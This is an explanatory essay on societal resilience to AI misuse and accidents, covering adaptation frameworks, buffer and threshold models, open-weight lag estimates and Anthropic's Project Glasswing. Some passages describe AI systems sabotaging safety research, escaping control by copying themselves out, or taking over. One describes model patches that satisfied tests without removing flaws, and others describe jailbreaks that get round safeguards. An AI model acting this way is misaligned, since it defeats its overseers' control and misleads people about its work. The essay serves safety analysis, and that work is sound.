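# Societal resilience to AI accidents and misuse: cybersecurity, biosecurity and independent watchdogs

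## What societal resilience to AI means

Societal resilience to AI is a society's capacity to keep adapting so that a given AI capability does less harm once people have access to it. The subject covers almost anything outside the AI model that affects how severe the harm is, such as spam filters, backup generators in hospitals, laws against fraud, and DNA suppliers' checks on their customers. Resilience complements the better-known approach to AI safety, in which developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests or keep it away from people who would abuse it.

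AI can cause harm through misuse, where a user intends the harm, or by accident, where nobody does. Fraud is an example of misuse. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), the source of much of the field's vocabulary, gives a less obvious example of an accident, in which institutions hand over one decision after another to AI systems because each handover looks efficient, until no human can check the decisions that matter.

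A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns an input into an output) anyone can download, run and alter. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that releasing weights is irreversible. A hosting site can delete its own copy of a model but not the copies on other people's machines. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. If that holds, capabilities that only a few companies can offer today, on servers they monitor, will be available on unmonitored hardware within about a year.

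### The path from a model to a harm

Bernardi and colleagues split the path from AI development to harm into five steps. In *development*, someone builds an AI capability. In *diffusion*, it becomes available to users. In *use*, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm. The *initial harm* is the first damaging event, and the *impact* is any further damage that follows from it.

The running example is spear phishing, which means sending a deceptive message tailored to one recipient to trick that person into giving away a password or other sensitive data. Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model that writes fluent, personal prose, and puts it on the market. A cybercriminal uses it to write to the employees of an arms manufacturer. The initial harm occurs when one of them falls for the message and the criminal gets into the company's confidential files. The criminal then sells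 the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns how to exploit its weaknesses, and people die as a result.

Someone can intervene at a point just before each step. Bernardi and colleagues call measures at the first two points capability-modifying interventions, because they change which capabilities exist or who can use them. Measures at the last three points are adaptation, which leaves the model and its availability unchanged.

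| Step | What can act just before it | In the phishing case |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Capability-modifying intervention | The developer trains the model to refuse to write such messages |
| Diffusion | Capability-modifying intervention | The developer offers the model only through its own servers and cuts off customers who break the terms of use |
| Use | Avoidance | The manufacturer makes staff names and contact details hard to find; the state visibly punishes phishing |
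| Initial harm | Defence | Mail software flags suspect messages; staff learn to spot them; very few employees can open the sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval |
| Impact | Remedy | The manufacturer has put false documents among the real ones; the government makes it less attractive for engineers with unwritten know-how to work for the foreign state |

The table sorts measures by the stage at which they have their effect, which may differ from when they are taken. Punishing a phisher counts as avoidance, even though it happens after the crime, because its main use is to deter the next one. The false documents must be on the server before a break-in, but they count as remedy because they don't keep the thief out and only make the stolen material less valuable.

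Bernardi and colleagues admit that the boundaries between steps are partly a matter of choice. This is even more true of accidents, which have no plan whose first success could mark the initial harm. They advise starting with one particular use or harm and working outwards. Bernardi's plain-language essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* shows why this matters, using an example in which the phishers are after ordinary people's money. The AI capability is the same as before, but planted documents would be useless here, and the sensible remedy is insurance or a compensation scheme.

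### Why safeguards in the model are not enough

Societal resilience would matter much less if developers could reliably stop their models from doing harm. Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons why they can't.

Controlling who can build an AI model of a given ability gets harder as the cost of training one falls. The computing needed to train GPT-3, an OpenAI language model released in 2020, cost at least $4.6 million by one estimate. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3 had needed. As chips and training methods improve, smaller and smaller groups can afford to reach any given level of ability, eventually perhaps even single people. A government that wanted to control all of them would have to supervise its citizens' computers, which Bernardi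 and colleagues think is neither workable nor desirable.

This argument is narrower than it may look. It concerns a *fixed* level of ability. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the Safety Report, and a government can keep an eye on the handful of companies that spend such sums. Bernardi and colleagues grant that rules aimed at whoever is currently in the lead may stay feasible. What slips out of control is the capability of a year or two ago, and that has become less dangerous only if something outside the model has changed in the meantime. (The policy researcher Helen Toner's term for the time available to make such changes, before a dangerous capability spreads, is an "adaptation buffer".)

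Safeguards also fail. Some developers leave them out on purpose. The French company Mistral, for example, has released weights without them so that users could build their own moderation. A small team with access to the weights can strip safeguards out cheaply. Users of closed models, whose weights stay with the developer, find "jailbreaks", prompts written to get round the safeguards. Weights can also leak, as those of Meta's Llama model did onto the open internet a week after the company began giving it to researchers on request. However, the Safety Report describes evidence that removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times as effective against later tampering as defences that developers add after training.

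Restricting an AI model's capabilities blocks good uses along with bad ones. A model that knows no virology is less helpful to a bioterrorist, but also to a student or a scientist trying to cure a disease. Similarly, attackers and defenders both need to find flaws in software, so a model that can't do this is less useful to both. Adaptation can be more selective, at least in principle, because it can protect a particular target or counter a particular crime without restricting the general capability.

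Together, these are good reasons not to rely on model safeguards alone. Whether adaptation can compensate for the safeguards' shortcomings is a separate empirical question that the argument so far doesn't settle.

### Resilience as a capacity

A spam filter is one adaptation, and sooner or later some phisher will get past it. Resilience, in Bernardi and colleagues' usage, is a society's capacity to keep coming up with the next measure. They describe the work as a cycle of three steps:

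1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks that AI creates or makes worse.
2. Find possible responses and judge which are worth having.
3. Put the chosen ones in place, measure whether they work, and start again.

The assessment begins with a "threat model", which describes one path from an AI capability to a harm, like the phishing story above. Different information helps at different times. Reports of who is using large amounts of computing power give an early hint of where new capabilities will appear. Tests before release show what a model can do, and usage data and incident reports show what people did with it. Early warning has sometimes led to early action. Two US government research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, funded work to harden infrastructure against cyberattacks because they expected AI that finds software flaws to become widely available.

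Choosing a response requires considering its cost and how much it would disrupt legitimate activity. Sometimes the right response doesn't exist yet and someone has to invent it, as engineers did with the airbag.

Somebody then has to act on the risk, and Bernardi and colleagues are not especially optimistic about this step. Serious measures against smoking came decades after its harms were widely understood. The people who understand a risk have to reach the people who can do something about it, who need money, technical skill and often the cooperation of other countries. AI's part in a harm can also be much more indirect and harder to trace than that of cigarettes.

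The Safety Report defines resilience somewhat differently, as a society's ability to resist a shock, absorb what gets through, recover and adapt before the next one. This definition follows the course of a shock, while Bernardi and colleagues follow the course of an AI capability, but the two fit together fairly well. Resisting covers avoidance and defence, absorbing and recovering are mostly remedy, and adapting corresponds to repeating the cycle.

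Societal resilience is hard to measure. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose three kinds of indicators: *vulnerability*, such as how far a country depends on digital services; *coping capacity*, such as its emergency services and how quickly its organisations install security fixes; and *adaptive capacity*, meaning longer-term policies and investments. They applied the framework to Australia using public data and found gaps, for example in stockpiles for health emergencies. But they could not determine whether Australia is resilient enough, because nobody has defined how much resilience is enough.

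### The comparison with road deaths

Bernardi's essay cites the car as proof that societies can do this. In Britain, road deaths reached a post-war peak of 7,985 in 1966 and had fallen to 5,125 by 1987, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1989), the record of Parliament's debates. Road Safety GB's *Figures confirm fall in road deaths in 2025* (2026) gives a final count of 1,556 for 2025, about a fifth of the peak. Traffic grew enormously over the period. Our World in Data calculates that at the 1950 death rate per mile, the United Kingdom would now have about 37,000 road deaths a year.

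Road deaths fell without cars getting slower. According to a history on the UK Parliament website, Britain introduced a general 70 mph limit in 1965 and a drink-driving limit in 1967, both close to the peak in deaths. Seat belts, airbags and crumple zones made crashes easier to survive. Although these are parts of the car, in the framework's terms they are closer to defence and remedy than to safeguards inside an AI model, because they leave the car as fast as it was and act only when something has already gone wrong. Together, these measures probably contributed a good deal to the fall in deaths, though the statistics don't separate the effect of any one of them from the rest, or from better roads and medicine.

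The comparison with road safety is weakest on speed. New British cars had to have front seat belts from 1967, but drivers did not have to wear them until 1983, sixteen years later, and the rule did not cover all back-seat passengers until 1991 (Health Foundation, *Front seat belts required in new cars*). AI has spread faster than the personal computer did, and the Safety Report counted at least 700 million weekly users of the leading systems in February 2026. Open-weight models trail the frontier by only 3 to 12 months, so the road-safety timetable looks far too slow for AI, whatever one thinks of the measures themselves.

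Defences against AI harms also differ from seat belts in that someone may be trying to defeat them, which matters more for misuse than for accidents. A phisher whose messages stop getting through will rewrite them, probably with the same AI system, and the defender will have to respond again. Even road safety is still incomplete. The number of people killed or seriously injured in Britain rose by 4% in 2025, although deaths alone fell by 3%.

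### A research subject of its own

In 2026 two large international documents each included a section on resilience. In the Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chaired with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, it is the last section of the chapter on risk management. Bengio and colleagues list measures from DNA screening to offline backups. They report that some practices, such as routines for responding to a cyberattack, are fairly mature, but that there is hardly any evidence of how well most measures work against AI-related harm in particular. Many of the examples come from older risks unrelated to AI. Funding for resilience was small compared with investment in AI itself, though the OpenAI Foundation had named resilience among the causes for a $25 billion pledge.

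The Singapore Consensus of July 2026 is a research agenda from a May meeting of more than 100 scientists, company staff and officials. The 2025 edition divided AI safety research into risk assessment, development and control. The new edition adds societal resilience as a "distinct fourth pillar" because the group judged, from growing numbers of misuse and malfunction incidents, that prevention alone is insufficient. This pillar covers monitoring how AI spreads and how people use it, responding to incidents, and building infrastructure for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human oversight), such as ways to identify an agent and trace its actions. The group expects frontier AI to cause some incidents even with safeguards in place.

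Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) welcome the growing attention to resilience but warn in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* that the term could become an empty buzzword. Technology companies already use it in promotional material and in arguments against regulation. Talk of resilience can also make each new AI capability sound inevitable and leave the people affected to adjust as best they can. Bernardi and colleagues hold AI capabilities fixed to isolate what the rest of society can contribute, but they still want developers to keep their safeguards. Simons and colleagues go further and ask what companies that deploy AI agents should do for everyone else's resilience, such as providing monitoring tools that let customers notice a failing agent in time to stop it.

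## How stronger defences could buy time

Resilience is worth paying for only if better defences change what AI systems can bring about, or at least when. The main argument is that they buy time. An AI system that could cause a catastrophe in a badly defended world might fail in a better defended one, and developers need a while to build a system that would succeed there too. In steps, the argument runs:

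1. For every route to a catastrophe there is a lowest level of AI capability that makes it feasible, the *catastrophe threshold*.
2. The threshold depends on the defences in place, so people can raise it without changing the AI.
3. AI capability takes time to grow, so AI systems reach a higher threshold later.
4. People can use the extra time to reduce the danger further.

Stronger defences clearly raise the level of AI capability at which an attack becomes feasible. A criminal who wants to shut down a hospital's computers needs a more capable AI system if the hospital has already fixed the known flaws in its software. "Feasible" is a useful simplification, since attacks succeed or fail partly by luck. It is less certain that raising this threshold buys useful time. If AI capability jumps suddenly, it may pass the higher threshold as easily as the old one, and extra months are worth little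 if nobody uses them well.

### Two moving lines

In a 2025 series of essays on the alignment problem (how to build very capable AI that does not turn against people), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines an AI developer's *capability frontier* as the most powerful AI it has built or deployed. Its *safety range* extends up to the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier within the range, and "hardening" the outside world is one way to widen the range. Carlsmith writes mainly about AI systems that escape human control, but he notes that the same framework applies to other risks that grow with capability.

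It becomes more useful with speeds attached. Put AI capability and the catastrophe threshold on one scale. Let frontier capability grow by *g* points a month while defenders raise the threshold by *r* points a month, and let *G* be the gap between the two today. The gap shrinks by *g* − *r* points each month, so if *g* is larger than *r*, it closes after

*G* / (*g* − *r*) months.

If defences improve at least as fast as AI does, the gap never closes.

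The following numbers are invented. The threshold is 100, and frontier models start at 88. They gain one point a month, and open-weight models follow four months behind. If the defences don't change, frontier models cross the threshold in month 12 and open-weight models in month 16. Now suppose defenders complete a one-off programme of improvements that raises the threshold to 106.

| Pace of AI progress | Models | Cross 100 in month | Cross 106 in month | Time gained |
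|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point a month | Frontier | 12 | 18 | 6 months |
| One point a month | Open-weight | 16 | 22 | 6 months |
| Two points a month | Frontier | 6 | 9 | 3 months |
| Two points a month | Open-weight | 10 | 13 | 3 months |

The programme buys half as much time when AI progresses twice as fast. The defences are just as good, but six points amount to fewer months. Anyone who promises that a measure will buy a year is therefore also forecasting AI progress.

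The speed of AI progress matters even more if the defensive work is continuous. Suppose defenders raise the threshold by half a point every month instead of by six points once. If AI progresses at one point a month, the gap closes after 12 / (1 − 0.5) = 24 months, twelve months later than with no defensive work. If AI progresses at two points a month, it closes after 12 / (2 − 0.5) = 8 months, only two months later. Small improvements in defence can add a lot of time once defences nearly keep pace with AI. If AI progresses at one point a month, raising the defenders' rate from 0.5 to 0.75 points a month doubles the time to 48 months.

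No such scale exists, and nobody has measured the threshold for any catastrophe, so the model can't predict how many months a real programme would gain. It does explain why two people who agree completely about a defence can disagree about whether it is worth much.

### Easier routes and repeated attempts

A society has a separate threshold for each route to a catastrophe, and the lowest one determines when a catastrophe first becomes feasible:

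*T* = min(*T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃, …).

Suppose an attack on the power grid becomes feasible at 100 and an engineered epidemic at 103 (again, both numbers are invented). Hardening the grid from 100 to 106 raises the lowest threshold only to 103, so it delays the first feasible attack by three months instead of six. Hardening the grid further, to 120, adds no more delay, though it still makes one of the two catastrophes less likely. Attackers will tend to look for the easier route, and defenders may not know which that is. This favours measures that help against many routes at once, such as plans for keeping essential services going in any emergency.

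Likelihood is what a sharp threshold leaves out. A group whose AI system is not quite good enough may still succeed one time in fifty, and it may try fifty times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each of 50 independent attempts has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. A defence that halves the chance per attempt to 1% lowers the overall chance to 39%. That is a large reduction, though less than half, and attackers can bring the overall chance back up to 63% by trying 100 times.

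If attackers make one attempt a month and each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one has succeeded passes 50% after 35 months. If a defence halves the chance per attempt to 1%, that takes 69 months. A defence can therefore delay a successful attack by years without making one impossible, as long as attackers don't try more often.

Attackers will probably make more attempts, because AI makes each one cheaper. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, compares costs on hacking tasks that two models solved every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28. If money is what limits an attacker, a defence that halves the success rate does not make up for a price cut of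 that size.

Real attempts are not independent, either. If the first fails because the target has fixed the relevant flaw, the other forty-nine may fail for the same reason, and the true total is lower than the formula gives. If the attackers learn from each failure, the true total is higher. Defenders can learn from failed attacks too, if someone notices them and passes the information on.

### When layers multiply

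Few defences stop nearly every attack, so defenders layer several weaker ones. If each of three layers stops 90% of the attacks that reach it, one attack in ten gets past the first layer, one in a hundred gets past the second, and one in a thousand gets past all three.

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. In general, the probability that layers A and B both fail is

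P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed),

and the second factor equals B's ordinary failure rate only when A's failure makes B's no more likely.

In the earlier example, the phishing messages that get past the mail filter are the ones that look most like ordinary mail, so they are also the most likely to fool employees. Employees who would spot 90% of phishing messages in general might spot only half of those that reach their inboxes. Then 5% of messages would get past both layers, rather than the 1% predicted by multiplying the two failure rates. In the worst case, any attack that beats one layer beats them all, so three layers are no better than one, and one attack in ten succeeds. This can happen if an attacker can use a stolen administrator password to switch off every protection at once. It can also happen if several security products are built on the same AI model, because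 they are likely to miss the same things.

Because the failure rates of independent layers multiply, better AI can weaken the defences as a whole more than it weakens any one layer. If a better model doubles each layer's failure rate from 10% to 20%, the share of attacks that get through three independent layers rises eightfold, from 0.1% to 0.8%. The best layers to add are therefore ones that fail for different reasons, including some that a better model doesn't weaken, such as patient records kept on paper.

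### Toner's adaptation buffer

In the worked example, open-weight models reached the threshold four months after frontier models. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), builds a strategy on this sort of interval, called an adaptation buffer. The buffer begins when people can see clearly what a coming AI capability would let bad actors do, and ends when that capability is widely available.

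The buffer ends because a fixed capability gets cheaper, as GPT-3's did. Chips and training methods improve, and small models can learn from the output of large ones. Toner therefore distinguishes between *frontier targets*, which aim a policy at whichever systems are the most advanced, and *fixed-capability targets*, which aim it at a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid. Frontier targets are more realistic because training a frontier model may take hundreds of thousands of leading chips. By contrast, models that fit on consumer graphics chips match the frontier's performance within a year or less, according to a study listed in *Open-weight models*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress.

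Toner imagines a world in which building a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium, at lower and lower enrichment. Inspectors could at first watch a few large facilities, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Toner rejects a permanent ban on access to a dangerous AI capability because it would likewise become more invasive and less effective each year, but agrees with the ban's supporters that AI could make mass-casualty attacks much easier.

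Developers and governments can lengthen the buffer by postponing its end, for example by keeping new frontier models private for some time before anyone releases an open equivalent. Toner supports limited delays of this kind. Researchers can also make the buffer start sooner by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. One method is the uplift trial, which measures how much better people do a task with AI than without it. OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner concluded in 2025 that the buffer for that capability had already begun.

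With the invented numbers, capability level 100 becomes widely available in month 16. If testers recognise the danger only when a frontier model reaches that level in month 12, the buffer lasts four months. If they foresee the danger in month 6, the buffer lasts ten months, and delaying open releases by two months extends it to twelve. Defenders have until the end of the buffer only if the safeguards on frontier models hold from month 12 onwards.

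Toner lists steps to take in the meantime, but warns that the list is a sketch by someone who is not a specialist in either field. In cybersecurity, the steps include helping infrastructure operators rework their practices, building the abilities of new frontier models into widely used defensive software, and planning the recovery from a major attack. In biosecurity, they include stockpiling protective equipment and improving the detection of outbreaks. Many of these steps need no AI. Nearly all are slow, so the length of the buffer matters a great deal.

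### How long the buffer is now

The easiest part of the buffer to measure is the lag between closed and open-weight models, which Epoch AI put at four months on average between January and late May 2026. Epoch compared models using an index that combines scores from many tests. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. This standard is generous to open-weight models, because they counted as having caught up if they came out ahead in at least 5% of samples when Epoch recalculated the index from resampled test results. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the average lag rose to six months. An earlier Epoch study found a lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

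The true lag may well be longer. Epoch says open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks (sets of test tasks that outsiders can't see), plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, open models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Part of that difference may come from the testing itself, because testers often protect private questions by running Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose versions don't always work perfectly. Epoch also notes that leading companies sometimes keep their most capable models to themselves, in which case the frontier is further ahead than public comparisons show.

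*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a newer estimate, using a different index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the first closed model to reach its score. The lag had been 64 days when its weights were released on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until the next strong open-weight release reduces it, so any single figure depends heavily on the date of measurement. The other flagship open-weight models in Raschka's examples were between 71 and 175 days behind at release.

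Overall scores can be a poor guide to dangerous abilities. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind by Raschka's measure when its weights came out. But in a joint test of its hacking ability, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it significantly below the most recent frontier models. (CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.) AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind at hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, and the seven-month figure comes from simulated company networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. AISI treats the seven-month figure as the weaker evidence, partly because there are few such networks.

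In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar lag using a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index. The leading open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored 160, while the best closed models scored 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief*, however, that some scores rest on only a few tests.

GLM-5.3 also ended a real buffer for defenders. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first AI model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own, and offered it only to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 was strong at the same kind of work. In the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques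 got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues were writing for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but Epoch's index supports the comparison, with Mythos Preview scoring 165, only slightly above GLM-5.3.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed as well as an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks, about five months after that model appeared. AISI concluded that the lag had broadly held while the ability available to everyone had risen.

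Most of these estimates of the lag fall between three and ten months, which is long enough to fix many software flaws but too short to retrain the staff of every water company or build a vaccine factory. Defenders would have to start projects like those before a frontier model has the dangerous ability, so they depend on forecasts.

### Carlsmith's sweet spot

Extra time is more useful at some stages of AI development than at others. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which frontier AI is capable enough to radically improve people's ability to handle dangerous AI, if they can get it to do the work, but has no realistic way to disempower humanity, given the countermeasures in place.

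In the threshold model, the sweet spot is the range of capability between the point where AI becomes a great help and the catastrophe threshold for an AI takeover. If AI becomes a great help at 90 and the takeover threshold is the invented figure of 100, frontier models that gain one point a month spend ten months in the sweet spot. Countermeasures that raise the threshold to 106 extend this to sixteen months. At two points a month, the sweet spot lasts five months without the countermeasures and eight with them.

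Carlsmith would spend much of this time on automated alignment research, in which AI systems work on how to give other AI systems safe motives and keep them under control. AI could also help prove that important software is secure, watch for AI systems acting without permission, and speed up the development of vaccines and diagnostic tests. It could improve forecasts of what the next models will be able to do, and it might help rival governments find agreements that each side can verify. Several of these uses would raise the threshold further and so lengthen the sweet spot.

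This reflects a race between two feedback loops. AI helps developers build more capable AI, which helps them build still more capable AI. AI can also help make AI safer, so people can safely use more capable systems, which can then help improve safety further. Carlsmith's strategy is to make the safety loop run faster than the capability loop or, where that isn't possible, to hold the capability loop back.

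If willingness to slow AI development is limited, there is a reason to save a pause for the sweet spot, when human researchers would get far more help from AI in the same amount of time. Carlsmith does not regard this as decisive, because countries and companies that practise restraint early may become better at it. There is also good reason to distrust anyone who pushes ahead quickly while promising to stop just before AI becomes too dangerous. Stopping in the sweet spot is risky too, because AI systems there are close to being able to take over, perhaps held back only by the countermeasures, and are probably good enough to speed up AI development if someone uses them for that.

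### Objections and replies

Capability is not really one quantity, since an AI system can be excellent at finding software flaws and poor at planning laboratory work. Carlsmith concedes this but replies that the picture still holds, because developers can try to stay out of unsafe regions instead of below a single line. The threshold model similarly needs a separate scale for each route to catastrophe, with its own gap and its own two speeds. A catastrophe first becomes feasible when the first of these gaps closes. Points on different scales can't be compared, but the gaps can still be compared by how many months each would take to close.

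A commenter on Carlsmith's essay accepts the single line as a reasonable simplification but raises a harder problem. The most capable AI a company could deploy safely if it did everything right may be very different from what it can deploy safely in practice, and everyone's survival depends on all the companies at once. Defences outside the model help here because securing a hospital's computers makes it harder to attack even with AI from the least careful company.

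The pace of progress is a more serious difficulty. On Epoch's general index, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and its GPT-5.5 scored 158 in April 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, above what an earlier trend would have predicted. The top score rose by about one point a month until April and by more than two points a month afterwards. Individual scores are uncertain by several points, so the exact ratio between these rates means little. Still, something like the doubling in the worked example seems to have already happened, and a given improvement in defences seems to buy less time now than it did a year ago.

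Toner admits that the strategy might not be enough if AI advances very quickly, and does not "particularly like our chances" if several new threats, economic disruption and geopolitical turmoil arrive together within a few years. Someone could also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave almost no buffer. Toner argues that making the most of whatever buffers exist is still better than trying to lock capabilities away for good. This is a fairly convincing reason to prefer the strategy, but defenders would still have little time to prepare if such a technique appeared.

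Defenders can recover some of the lost months by using AI themselves, so that *r* rises along with *g*. Suppose AI progress doubles from one point a month to two, and defensive progress doubles from half a point to one. The 12-point gap then closes in 12 months, compared with 8 months if only AI progress had doubled and 24 months if neither had. Not all defensive work speeds up equally, though. AI can write a software fix in minutes, but it can do little to speed up a hospital's annual budgeting or the passage of a law through parliament.

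There may also be no sweet spot, because AI good enough to transform safety research may already be good enough to take over. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously, along with two milder ones. AI development might pass through the sweet spot too fast for it to matter, or people might be unable to get useful safety work out of the AI because they can't judge its quality or because the AI sabotages it. Carlsmith argues that people have some influence over these outcomes. Better countermeasures widen the sweet spot, and different kinds of help may become available at different levels of capability, so AI might assist with negotiations well before it can do alignment research. If the sweet spot still doesn't exist, the case for buying time against a takeover is much weaker. The case for buying time against misuse is less affected, because stockpiles and offline backups work without help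 from advanced AI.

Toner's claim doesn't cover AI takeover. Toner argues that people have long experience of powerful tools falling into the wrong hands, but none of machines smarter than themselves. The danger could also come sooner. In the worked example, a criminal without access to frontier models has to wait until month 16, but a frontier model that acts against its own developers could be dangerous in month 12, before the lag of open-weight models has given anyone extra time. Carlsmith would reply that many defences help against both misuse and takeover. Better cybersecurity, for example, makes it harder for an AI system to copy itself out of a company's computers or take over someone else's. But Carlsmith expects that with superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), limiting what it can do will eventually not be enough, and its motives will have to be safe too. Defences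 can therefore delay the point at which safety depends on the AI's motives, and alignment researchers have to use that time to make those motives safe.

Finally, defences could make people complacent. Toner ends by warning that any reader who feels able to relax has misunderstood, and Carlsmith worries that hopes of help from AI will give developers who want to push ahead an excuse to do so. In the threshold model, raising the threshold to 106 means frontier models cross it in month 18 instead of month 12. If developers respond by speeding up from 1 to 1.5 points a month, frontier models gain the necessary 18 points in 12 months, which cancels the whole delay. Even a smaller increase, to 1.2 points a month, removes three of the six months. Better defences don't have to make people complacent, and Toner wants them alongside limited delays in the spread of dangerous capabilities. But defenders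 can count on the full six months only if AI development doesn't speed up.

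## Giving defenders the strongest model first: Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is the clearest case so far of an AI developer deliberately giving defenders extra time. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would keep Claude Mythos Preview off general release, so that selected organisations could use it to fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. Withholding the model was a capability-modifying intervention meant to allow time for adaptation.

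A *vulnerability* is a security flaw in software, an *exploit* is a working method of attacking through that flaw, and a *patch* is a change that removes it. Finding vulnerabilities and building exploits used to take rare expertise. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had built exploits for many of them. It had done nearly all of this without human guidance. One flaw had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

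### Who got the model and why others didn't

Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon, and it did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block dangerous uses. It planned to test new safeguards on a less capable model first. Willison (2026) backed the restricted release on the day of the announcement in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

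The eleven outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic expected them to search their own code for flaws, test finished programs without looking at the source code, and stage attacks on their own systems to find weak points. They could also scan open-source code, which anyone can read and reuse and which most commercial products contain.

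Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to organisations that support open-source software. The split looks lopsided in hindsight because finding flaws turned out to be easier than fixing them.

### One flaw from discovery to installation

Billions of devices use a code library called wolfSSL to secure their connections. When one of these devices visits a bank's website, the site proves its identity with a certificate, a digital document signed by an authority that the device trusts. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL and built an exploit that could forge certificates. An attacker could have used it to host a fake bank website that looked legitimate.

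A flaw like this goes through five stages:

1. **Discovery.** The model reads the code and produces a candidate, which may be a crash it has caused or only a hypothesis about a weakness.
2. **Triage.** A specialist, usually at one of six outside security firms, reproduces the problem, decides whether it is real and reassesses how serious it is. Someone then checks for an existing fix and writes a detailed report.
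3. **Disclosure.** The report goes privately to the software's maintainers, who in open-source projects are often volunteers. Under the policy in force throughout 2026, they normally had 90 days before Anthropic published the flaw, or seven if attackers were already using it.
4. **Fix.** The maintainers confirm the problem, then write, test and release a patch.
5. **Installation.** Everyone who runs the software has to update it. With a library like wolfSSL, device makers first have to build the new version into their own products.

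Human labour limits the pace at every stage after the first. In *Project Glasswing: An initial update*, published in May, Anthropic reported that high- or critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

AI can write patches too, but someone has to check them. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two frontier models to fix six serious and complex vulnerabilities under varying conditions. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack and did not wrongly change how the program behaved. Few patches passed. The models often closed some routes and left others open, or added a check that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. Six difficult cases are weak evidence about routine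 flaws, and Anthropic saw better results when companies repaired their own code and didn't have to persuade a stranger that the flaw was real. In three weeks, users of its Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with a generally available model.

### From candidates to patches

By 22 May, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview. The model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high- or critical-severity. Reviewers had checked 1,752 (28%) of the 6,202. Of these, 1,587 (91%) were real, and 1,094 (62%) were also as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 (14%).

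Only 1.2% of the serious candidates had therefore led to a patch, but nobody had yet reviewed most of the rest. The launch was also just six weeks earlier, about halfway through a 90-day disclosure window. Anthropic applied the 62% rate from the reviewed candidates to all 6,202 and estimated that nearly 3,900 would prove to be serious, which assumes that the flaws reviewers checked first resemble the others.

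Anthropic (2026) has since updated the counts on a public dashboard, which covers flaws of every severity and includes those found by its other models.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 1,900 (8.3% of candidates) | 6,376 (16.8% of candidates) |
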